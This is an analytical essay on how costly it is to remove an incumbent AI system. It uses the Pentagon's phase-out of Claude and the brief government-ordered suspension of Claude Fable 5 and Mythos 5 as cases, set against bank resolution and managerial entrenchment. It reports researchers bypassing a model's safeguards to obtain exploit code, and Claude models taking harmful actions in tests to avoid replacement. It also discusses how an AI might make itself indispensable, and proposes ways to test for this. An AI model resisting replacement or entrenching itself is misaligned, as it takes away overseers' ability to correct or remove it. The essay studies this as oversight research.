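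The bank with the suspect fraud-screening model faces the same choice. It would lose £4 million a month without a model, and needs fourteen months to replace the one it has. Suppose a compromised model would let through an extra £5 million of fraud a month. If the bank thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is compromised, the expected harm is £1.5 million a month, and keeping the model until the replacement is ready saves an expected £35 million over the fourteen months. If the chance is above 80%, the bank would expect to lose less by shutting the model off immediately.

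A phase-out suited the Pentagon's main complaint, which was about contract terms. It would have been a poor response to another of Michael's worries, that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or misled it on purpose. Leaders who thought this was already happening would have had to weigh months of corrupted intelligence against months without Claude. Their decision to keep it in Maven suggests that they thought sabotage was unlikely or that losing Claude in wartime would be worse, but the public record doesn't show which.

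The Pentagon used its formal authority to announce Claude's removal in February, when it had no other model running on its classified networks, but it gave up Claude only as other models took over. A government can therefore announce a removal before it has a replacement and wait to stop using the system until it has one. So the case does less to counter the strong claim that authority is useless without a replacement than it first appears to.

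### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning.

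The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied, but objected that the problem was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

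Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the department's letter called "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

For most customers, S and ℓ were both small. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best before Fable 5. Someone who had moved a project to Fable 5 on Tuesday could move it back to their previous model on Friday night. They lost some capability, since Anthropic had described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. But ℓ was only the difference between the two models, and T was 19 days.

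There is little evidence of what customers did in those 19 days. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot programming assistant had offered Fable 5 since the model's release, suspended it on 12 June and told users that the other Claude models still worked. Copilot users could continue by selecting another model from a list. Switching took more work for companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every program that called the model, disable it or send its requests elsewhere, and check whether the substitute met their promises to customers and their rules on data. The firm also warned about software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company with such software might have depended on Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

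Neither source reports how many customers switched, waited or went to a competitor. The British politician Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes his complaint as a sign of growing concern about relying on foreign AI. Taken literally, the complaint also suggests that D was low, because an organisation that is still testing a product usually has another way to do the work.

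The older models were an easy fallback, but they may have had the same fault. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and two models from other companies could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of those flaws. If those tests are a fair guide, moving customers to the older models did nothing to prevent the specific behaviour in Amazon's report. The government may have worried more broadly that a method for bypassing the safeguards would eventually release abilities that only the new model had, though Anthropic says the method released none.

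Fable 5 came back slightly changed, with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic had trained it, and it blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so some customers now lose the better model for individual questions.

### Other explanations for the difference

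| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Presidential order and supply-chain-risk designation | Export-control directive |
| Time allowed | Six months | None |
| Who had to act | Many military offices and contractors | Anthropic |
| Who bore most of the loss | The Pentagon itself | Anthropic and its customers |
| Time in use before the order | More than a year | Three days |
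| Substitutes at the time | No other model running on classified networks | Older Claude models, and rivals' |
| Time until use stopped | About seven months | Less than seven hours |

The orders set much of the timing. An office with six months to comply has little reason to finish in one, and Anthropic would have broken the law by taking a week to withdraw Fable 5. But the deadlines also partly reflected dependence. Trump's order gave the Pentagon time to phase Claude out, presumably because he or his advisers knew that the Pentagon couldn't stop using it at once, and the Pentagon still missed the deadline. The government could demand an immediate stop to Fable 5 partly because so little relied on it.

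Control over access differed too. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a service it could close to everyone in one evening, whereas someone might have had to change each of dozens of separate military programs. This difference could explain a gap of days or weeks, but it explains seven months less well, because the swap itself took minutes on a classified network. People spent the rest of the time on approvals, rebuilding and putting the job off.

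OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o helps distinguish control from dependence. OpenAI's central control let it remove the model from ChatGPT in a day, even though many people relied on it, but did not make the removal last. The comparison is imperfect because some users wanted GPT-4o back out of affection, and no government had ordered its removal.

The expectation that the order would be reversed slowed the Pentagon's removal of Claude, and the same expectation could delay the removal of a system that is easy to replace. Suppose an office would have to spend 10 units of money to rebuild its workflows, and sees a 40% chance that the government will withdraw the order before the deadline. Waiting saves it 4 units on average, so it should wait unless it expects to lose more than that by being late. This holds whether or not its staff like Claude or distrust the alternative.

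They had some reason to hope until late September. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the government's wider measures against Anthropic, though she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Ten days later the BBC reported that use of Claude had ended. Michael had already promised to finish by the end of September, so the ruling may have made no difference.

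Dependence and the hope of a reversal are hard to separate, because the more an office would have to rebuild, the more it saves by waiting. An office that had built nothing around Claude would have saved nothing by waiting, even if it was sure of a settlement.

Anthropic called the government's order against Fable 5 a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible. Customers who believed this could put off difficult work for a few weeks instead of paying to change supplier. The 19 days without access are therefore weak evidence of what customers would have lost under a permanent ban.

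The most important difference may be who bore D. The Pentagon was removing a tool that its own staff were using in a war, so it bore most of D. The Commerce Department was taking a product away from other people, and it acted on evidence that Anthropic considered very weak. An official who bears little of D needs less evidence before acting. That fits what happened, but so does hostility towards Anthropic, which some of the people Jeremy Kahn quoted suspected, or a sincere belief that the danger was enormous.

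Two cases with at least five differences between them can't show how much of the gap is due to dependence. They do show that a government can get a widely available frontier model switched off in an evening. They also show that a powerful organisation may take seven months to remove a supplier it strongly wants to be rid of, even with a valid order and threats to people's careers. Both withdrawals were individual removals, so neither shows what would be lost if every frontier model were stopped.

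The differences among Pentagon offices are more informative, since the offices all faced the same order, deadline and dispute. Reuters found people who had already returned to Excel and others who were putting off the change while they finished workflows on Claude. Scientific American had expected people with the most customised workflows to bear the heaviest burden. Dependence would produce this pattern, but the evidence is a handful of anonymous interviews, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

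### Measuring the loss

Nearly everything known about ℓ in these two cases comes from people's impressions, which conflict. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Months earlier, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. The companies may have improved their models in between, but Michael was also defending the change, while the contractor opposed it.

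The most precise figure comes from an official who told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and complained that it wouldn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email. Those restrictions would slow users down even if the platform ran Claude, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure the effect of removing Claude.

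A sudden interruption can give a better estimate of what people lose when a model is withdrawn than a planned phase-out can, because nobody has time to prepare. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 at once, but programmers who had never moved to it kept the models they were already using. Researchers could match programmers who had moved to Fable 5 by 12 June with similar programmers who had stayed on older Claude models, and compare how much code each group finished before and after that evening. If output fell only in the first group, the difference would estimate what people lost by going back to an older model.

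The estimate would still be too low for a system people had used for years. Three days is too short for anyone to forget how they worked before, and programmers who adopt a model within days of its release are probably better than most at changing tools. It would also be a poor measure of S at a place like the Pentagon, where people had to rebuild software and get it approved before the replacement could do the same work. To measure S there, an organisation would have to record how many hours staff in each office spent on the change and how much that office had built on the old model.

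## How removal costs grow over time

The Pentagon could have rejected Claude with almost no difficulty in late 2024, when the model first met the department's security requirements. Little more than a year later, the Pentagon needed seven months to stop using Claude. This kind of rise in removal costs is called entrenchment. It can happen by drift, as people make separate choices that each suit them at the time, or by design, when an incumbent works to become hard to remove.

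### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of drift in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that change is slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could have kept cars out with a by-law, but had little reason to. By 1970 it had plenty of evidence about smog and road deaths, but a ban would have been much harder because its residents lived miles from the shops and relied on cars to reach them.

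Both sides of the evidence threshold p > D/H change over time. Experience with a harmful system raises p, the owner's suspicion, while growing dependence raises D. Suppose p starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a year, and D/H starts at 5%. If D/H rises by 5 points a year, the owner has reason to act after one year, but if it rises by 15 points a year, p always stays below D/H.

The dilemma therefore arises only when dependence grows faster than knowledge, which doesn't always happen. For example, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. A good substitute can also make a late change feasible. Manufacturers had used CFCs in refrigerators for more than forty years when chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments still phased them out, partly because industry could make other refrigerants.

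### Reliance by small steps

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could gradually grow. A company's AI systems first write emails and handle paperwork, then run projects, departments and eventually supply chains too large for anyone to manage by hand. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, and once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, they lose the skills to take the work back. Armed forces face the same pressure, because one without AI would lose to one that had it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people could lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", as shutting the AI off becomes too disruptive.

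Competing firms may foresee this outcome and still fail to prevent it. Suppose ten banks are each deciding whether to hand more of their work to the same AI model. Doing so saves a bank 1 in costs. A bank that does it alone also takes business worth 4 from its rivals, and a bank that alone refuses loses business worth 4. But each bank that hands over its work makes the model harder for a regulator to stop, and this extra danger costs every bank 0.3. Each bank does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. If all ten go ahead, none wins business from the others, and each saves 1 but loses 3 to the extra danger, which leaves it 2 worse off than if none had.

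*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do all this work, those in charge will have less reason to look after everyone else. Governments that live on oil revenue, and so don't need their citizens' taxes, already tend to be less answerable to them.

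Emerson's account of power can also be applied to whole populations. A strike is a kind of off switch, and it works because the employer can't run the factory without the strikers. If machines could replace them, the strike would no longer work. AI could therefore become harder to remove while the people who might want it removed have less bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning a skill before any machine can replace it. A student who expects AI to take over translation in five years has little reason to train as a translator, and an agency has little reason to train her. This leaves fewer human translators to fall back on even before AI can do the work, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. Attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes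 them dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests a partial answer for armed forces, which is that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. A similar agreement would change the choice in the banking illustration, because nobody would lose business by holding back. Any such agreement would need inspectors who could tell whether a human was really in control.

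### Whether the drift would continue

The most detailed reply, a set of rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of the argument about competition but doubts its conclusion. It argues that people would still own the AI systems and receive the income, which governments could tax. If AI were aligned, meaning that it did what its users intended, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them of a disaster and every reason to agree to avoid it. A more likely result, it argues, is that a small group ends up with nearly all the power. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

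This reply assumes that formal authority remains effective. Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and someone with no wages has nothing to live on if that protection fails. People can also keep an office after it has lost its power. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. However, British monarchs lost much of their power to Parliament after a civil war and a revolution rather than gradually, which supports the notes' view that people with power notice when they are losing it.

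But D could still rise even if the notes are right about who would hold power. A small group of owners who got all their income from AI would lose it by switching the AI off, so they might be slower than anyone else to do so. The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that refusing might be a grave mistake. A high removal cost is often a sign that something is useful, and few people worry about how much they depend on electricity. The high cost becomes a problem if those who judged the AI to be well aligned turn out to be wrong.

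In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the pressures that reinforce reliance on AI but omit those that oppose it. People organise, go to court, and push back when they feel someone is taking a choice away from them. At the Pentagon, for example, leaders' alarm at depending on one supplier helped end that dependence. Jedlička offers his historical comparisons as a guide to what might happen, not as evidence that resistance would be strong enough, and he includes lock-in among the forces at work. His argument gives good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but a conflict over AI could increase dependence as well as reduce it.

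Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time, H_agency(t), from the probability that they keep or recover it, Q_agency. H_agency(t) runs from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1. The Pentagon's ability to do without Claude was low in February 2026 but had recovered by October. A society that could switch off its AI only after ten years of retraining would have little power to do so today but might still have a good chance of regaining that power.

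*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether people need to control AI directly if they keep control of the things they care about. A train passenger, for example, chooses where to go without driving the train. Indirect control is a sensible aim in ordinary conditions, but it is less reassuring when the train is heading the wrong way, because the passenger then needs a brake or someone who can be trusted to use it.

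### A fallback that nobody uses

A simple illustration shows how fast removal cost could grow without anyone making a decision. Suppose an office hands a job to an AI system and keeps a team of people who can do all of it. The team never practises, and each year it loses 20% of whatever capacity it has left. Doing without the job entirely would cost 90, and the office fears a harm of 100. After t years,

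D(t) = 90 × (1 − 0.8^t)

| Years without practice | Share of the job the team could do | Removal cost D | Suspicion needed before removal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 18 | 18% |
| 2 | 64% | 32.4 | about 32% |
| 5 | 33% | 60.5 | about 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 80.3 | about 80% |

At the start, the office can stop the system on any suspicion of harm, because the team can take over at no loss. Five years later, the office needs to be about 60% sure that the harm is coming. If the harm were 60 instead of 100, the office would by then have no reason to stop the system even if it were certain of the harm. The system has not changed, and the organisation chart still lists the team as the backup.

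The threshold rises by 18 points in the first year and by about 7 in the fifth, so an office that first reviews its backup after five years has missed the period when D rose fastest. The 20% rate is invented. Studies of skill loss suggest that the effect is real for some tasks, but they give no general rate, and a team might forget very little for two years and then suddenly lose its most experienced member.

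The loss from doing without the job may grow too. If the office finds more uses for the system and the figure of 90 rises by 10% a year, D after five years is about 97 instead of 60. The two kinds of growth multiply each other and often have the same cause, because an office that gives more work to the system gives its people less practice.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem leaves people time to understand it and respond. That is true if they measure how D is changing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and what share of GDP it produces. Those figures would show how much people use AI, not what they would lose by stopping. In the illustration, the system does the same amount of work every year, so such figures could miss a change in D.

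### AI companies and their own models

The companies that build AI models have become some of their heaviest users. The Decoder reports that before February 2025 Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic put into use. By autumn 2026 the figure was 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) puts the March figure at 1%. People and AI worked together on more than 90% of the research, and none of it was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

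Anthropic produced these figures itself, although the scale for the share of research that Claude leads comes from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit. The figures show that the company is using Claude much more, but they don't estimate what it would lose by switching the model off.

The speed-up from AI is a better guide to that loss. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from before Anthropic announced its Mythos models, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. At that rate, ten days' work with AI would take sixteen days without it, so a month without AI would set the engineers back by about eleven days. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).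 Even a doubling would mean a loss of only fifteen days a month, compared with the twenty-seven someone would expect if they read the 90% figure as the share of output at risk.

The true loss could still be larger. The calculation assumes that engineers who stopped using AI would work as fast as they did before they had it. But they would now be working on a lot of code that Claude wrote, some of which nobody may know well. The speed-up has probably also grown since these estimates. In early November, Europa Press reported that Anthropic believed its progress was about to accelerate drastically.

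A developer that had to stop only its newest model could go back to the previous one and lose just the difference between them, as most of Fable 5's customers did. Going back works less well if the developer suspects a fault shared by the whole model family. The suspect model may also have helped to write its successor's training code or the monitors meant to watch that successor. Anthropic screens each action before its agents carry it out, and Reuters reports that the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 21,000 actions. Blocking one action disrupts very little, so this record doesn't show how the company would behave if it had to stop all 30,000 agents at once.

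Competition makes removal more damaging to a company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, analyzes Anthropic's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In his account, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the rest of the industry does. The eleven lost days would then matter mainly because other companies had not lost them.

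This gives a class removal one advantage over an individual one. If every developer had to stop, none would have a substitute, but they wouldn't fall behind one another. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and expects its figures on AI-led research to shift if companies coordinated their pace. A company that worries more about its rivals than about lost work could lose less from a pause that everyone observed than from one it observed alone.

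### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

Removal costs can drift upward without anyone intending it. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled managers who raise them deliberately, by spending the firm's money on assets that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. For example, a chief executive who knows railways buys more railways, even when the firm would do better to invest elsewhere. Replacing the executive then becomes expensive, which protects the job and brings higher pay and more freedom over strategy.

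This simplified version uses invented numbers. Suppose that an investment of I brings in 20√I if the current manager runs it and 12√I if the best available replacement does. Under the current manager, the firm's profit is highest when I is 100, where it takes in 200 and makes a profit of 100. If the manager invests 225 instead, the firm takes in 300, but its profit falls to 75.

The manager gains from this because the firm has already spent the money when the board considers a dismissal. By dismissing the manager, the board would lose the difference between the two managers' takings, which is 80 if the firm invested 100 and 120 if it invested 225. If the board feared a fraud that would cost 150, it would need to be 80% sure of the fraud before dismissing the manager, up from 53%. The overspending costs shareholders 25 in profit and raises the cost of removing the manager by 50%.

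A board may knowingly tolerate a manager's deliberate overspending. If it had hired the replacement before any money was spent, that person could have made a profit of at most 36, by investing 36. Shareholders prefer the 75 they get under the current manager, so they keep that manager despite the overspending. The manager can overspend this way only by being more talented than the replacement.

The model also shows why entrenchment is hard to prove: a good manager who invests in what they do best may buy the same railway as one who is trying to become hard to replace. A board could look for choices that make the manager harder to replace without increasing profit, such as leaving a major client's terms unwritten so that only the manager knows them. On a smaller scale, a programmer who never explains their code can leave a project with a truck factor of one, meaning that losing that one person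 could stall it, whether they intended this or were just busy.

### Rulers who avoid naming an heir

An autocrat has a more serious version of the manager's problem, because losing office can mean prison or death. Political scientists call one part of it the crown-prince problem. Once everyone knows who the heir is, anyone who wants to remove the ruler has a replacement to support, and the heir has a motive to hasten the succession. A ruler who names no heir, and regularly moves capable deputies before they gain a following, forces plotters to risk a civil war over who comes next.

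Evidence suggests that rulers without a clear heir are easier to depose, even though they are harder to replace. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that fewer lost their thrones by force where the eldest son inherited than under other rules of succession. In *Countering Coups* (2017), Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that modern dictatorships with formal rules of succession had fewer coup attempts.

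The usual explanation is that uncertainty about the succession also threatens the ruler. Nobles or generals who don't know who will rule next may fear losing everything when the ruler dies, which gives them a reason to seize power first. An eldest son gives them an heir to support. He is also usually much younger than his father and can wait, whereas a brother of the king's age may never get another chance. Under this rule, a son can be the heir before he is ready to govern.

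Some of this pattern may have other causes, since stable kingdoms may have found it easier to adopt and keep an orderly succession rule. But the pattern still counts against the idea that becoming irreplaceable always makes an incumbent safe. A clear successor makes a ruler easier to remove, but it can reduce the desire to remove the ruler even more. The Pentagon's fear of suddenly losing Claude worked in much the same way.

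### Whether AI systems would seek to be needed

An AI system might raise its own removal cost for the same reason a manager does. According to the instrumental argument, a system with almost any goal would achieve less of it after a shutdown, so it would have some reason to avoid one even if it didn't care about survival for its own sake. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists becoming indispensable among the possible responses to human override, and discusses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's objection that such reasoning establishes weak tendencies at most. The argument also assumes that the system is sure of its goal, whereas the robot in the off-switch game has a reason to leave the switch alone because it might be wrong about its goal.

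Some Claude models took harmful actions in tests to avoid being replaced, which shows that a model may resist removal. But those tests covered only short periods in a staged crisis. A model would take months to make itself needed, and it might do so without any act that anyone would call harmful, since each step could look like good service.

There seems to be no established test for whether a model makes itself harder to replace. One approach would be to give a model the same long project twice and tell it in one case that a different model will take over next month. Other models and human engineers would then try to continue the work from the code and notes it left. If they consistently found one version harder to continue, the model's expectations would be affecting how replaceable it made itself. Evaluators could also check whether a model that advises a company recommends training staff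 and keeping a second supplier as often as an independent consultant would.

A bad result would not prove that the model wanted to stay. Developers tend to keep and extend the models that customers return to, and customers may return to a model partly because they can no longer manage without it. This selection could produce models that encourage dependence even if nobody intended it and no model had a goal of its own. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the related point that even if no single system behaves badly, people could come to depend on AI for thinking they once did themselves.

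At present, the companies that sell AI have the clearest motive to raise removal costs. In the bargaining example with the bank, the supplier gained half of any increase in D. A supplier can raise D by storing a customer's history in a form that no other model can read, or by offering tools that work only with its own agents. These features may also be useful, so they are as hard to judge as the manager's railway.

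Competition gives customers some protection, because a supplier that wants to win a rival's customers has to make it easy for them to switch to it. Competition can also lead suppliers to offer low initial prices. The supplier in that example could extract 20 from the bank once D had reached 60, so it could afford to discount its initial price by almost that much to win the contract. A bank that compared only first-year prices might choose the supplier that would later be hardest to leave.

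## Ways to keep a system removable

An owner can reduce the removal cost, D = S + ℓT + qR, one term at a time. Legal and technical work done in advance reduces S, the one-off cost of switching. A ready successor shortens T, the time until a replacement works, and practice at managing without the system lowers ℓ, the monthly loss. The expected loss from people who leave or rebel, qR, is harder to plan for, as the Swiss authorities found when Credit Suisse failed in 2023.

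### Planned exits

A regulator can switch off a bank by closing it. In 2008 governments rescued large banks with public money because closing them would have interrupted payments and spread losses to other banks. In 2011 the G20 countries endorsed standards that call for each of the largest banks to have a resolution plan, or living will. The plan sets out which services must continue if the bank fails, who will bear the losses and how the bank will get cash in its first days under new control. The plan reduces S and T, but banks have to simplify their structures and issue debt that can absorb losses. Regulators mostly test the plans by reading them. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the country's eight most important banks.

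The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories. One of these, substitutability, is meant to measure how hard a bank would be to replace. A bank scores higher in this category if it processes more payments, holds more assets for clients, or underwrites and trades more securities. Banks with high total scores must hold more capital, which gives them a reason to stay replaceable but doesn't directly reduce D.

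The indicator is crude because it measures how much business a bank does, not how quickly rivals could take over that business. The committee also caps the substitutability score, because a few banks dominated some of these services so heavily that the category affected total scores more than the committee had intended. A bank at the cap can become even harder to replace without raising its score.

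Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, a financial firm must consider whether a technology supplier is "not easily substitutable" before signing a contract for a critical function. The firm also needs a documented and tested exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house. The contract must require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. That requirement would have been little help when Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 without notice.

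When European regulators decide which technology suppliers are critical to the financial system, they also consider whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to them. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* announced the first list in November 2025. The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Supervisors can examine whether customers could move their data and programs elsewhere, and can recommend changes. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using a listed supplier, though this power would be hardest to use against the suppliers with the fewest substitutes.

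### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was the first bank of global importance to come close to using its resolution plan. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, attributed the bank's collapse to repeated scandals and management errors that lost it the confidence of clients and investors. In October 2022 clients withdrew as much as 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank recovered somewhat, but withdrawals surged again in March 2023 after several American banks failed. By then, FINMA had rated the bank's emergency plan for its Swiss business "effective" and its wider preparations "adequate", according to finews.asia's *Finma*.

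The most detailed account of the plan is *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. On Sunday 19 March, FINMA was ready to wipe out the shareholders, turn more than 50 billion francs of debt into new shares and appoint new managers. The bank would have reopened on Monday with a very high capital ratio of about 44% and access to 100 billion francs from the central bank. Months of preparation had cut the time FINMA needed to carry out the plan to five days.

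The authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. Credit Suisse's shareholders got UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, but UBS gave up this guarantee that August.

The Swiss authorities feared that imposing such large losses on bondholders in a nervous market would spread the crisis. They also doubted that the plan would restore confidence in the bank, and some legal questions remained, including how American securities law would apply to the new shares. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter was unwilling to make Switzerland the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes*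 (2023).

The plan had reduced S and T, but the authorities' main worry was closer to qR. Credit Suisse's clients could leave as easily as OpenAI's staff, and extra capital would not necessarily persuade them to stay. A sale to UBS offered the clients a bank they already trusted. The authorities had not planned for a sale under their resolution powers because they thought Credit Suisse was too large and complex for one. The Financial Stability Board now recommends preparing more than one method.

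People still dispute whether the plan would have worked. The board concludes that the authorities could have carried it out, though the board wrote the standards it was judging. It also reports that most of the foreign officials and private institutions a Swiss expert group consulted thought the risk of a global financial crisis was much less serious than the Swiss authorities did, but nobody can test either view now.

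An unused plan can still be valuable. FINMA would have used this one if the talks had failed that Sunday, so the government did not have to accept whatever terms UBS wanted. But the sale used up the country's most obvious replacement, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS if it fails.

### Practised absence

American bank supervisors have long advised banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, mainly to catch fraud. Someone who hides losses often has to adjust the records every few days, and a colleague who takes over the work may notice what is wrong. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken very little holiday the year before.

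Compulsory leave also shows whether anyone else can do the job, but only if a colleague takes over and the absent employee can't log in. The bank pays for cover and accepts slower work for a fortnight. Surveys of fraud investigators suggest that organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation lose less per fraud, but they may also be more careful in other ways.

When the absent party is an AI model, the same practice can help with both sides of the evidence threshold, p > D/H. People who take over the model's work keep their skills, which limits D. They may also notice something the model always let through, which changes p, the suspicion that it is faulty.

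Google used planned outages to expose dependence on Chubby, a service that helps programs on many machines coordinate, for instance by letting only one of them change a file at a time. The worldwide version failed so rarely that engineers built other services that could not work without it, and users noticed when it did fail. In any quarter when real failures had not already brought Chubby down to its reliability target, Google's engineers switched it off for a while. Teams therefore found out soon after they had come to rely on it, while their programs were still easy to change. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from Google on running large services, advises "Don't overachieve", because users build on the reliability they experience and not on what the supplier promised.

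Deliberate outages can be short. A service whose operators promise 99.99% uptime can be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If real failures have used up 3 of those minutes, engineers can shut the service down for the other 10 without breaking the promise.

A ten-minute outage is long enough to expose a program that crashes without Chubby. It would show much less about a hospital's dependence on an AI system, because staff could wait for the system to return. The outage therefore has to last long enough to cause the loss that the owner wants to measure.

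### Ready successors

Managers can prepare someone's successor by giving a deputy real periods in charge, or by rotating staff between jobs so that several people know each one. Rotation reduces expertise somewhat, since someone who changes jobs every two years may never master any of them. A deputy also has to be willing to take over, as OpenAI's board found with Mira Murati.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a deputy is a second supplier that already does some of the work. The bank with the fraud-screening model needs fourteen months to replace it, so D is £32 million even with clerks halving the monthly loss to £2 million. If sending a tenth of its payments to a second supplier's model cut the replacement time to six months, D would fall to £16 million (4 + 2 × 6). For a feared harm of £100 million, the bank could then act when it put the chance of that harm at 16% instead of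 32%. But it would have to pay for two contracts and check two sets of results. The Pentagon accepted similar burdens when it moved from Claude to several companies' models.

A second supplier may not have room for everyone who needs it. Suppose three suppliers each serve a third of the market and can each handle 20% more work than they do now. If one shuts down, the other two can take on only 40% of its customers' work. A bank with a contract that reserves capacity at a second supplier will have a better chance of being served than one that has only identified a supplier to contact.

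Customers can also go back to an older model, as they could when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. If the older model keeps handling some requests, as Claude Opus 4.8 did after Fable 5 returned, its faults are more likely to be found before anyone needs it as a full replacement. An older Anthropic model does not help a customer who has to leave Anthropic altogether, and any replacement may share the fault that led to the removal.

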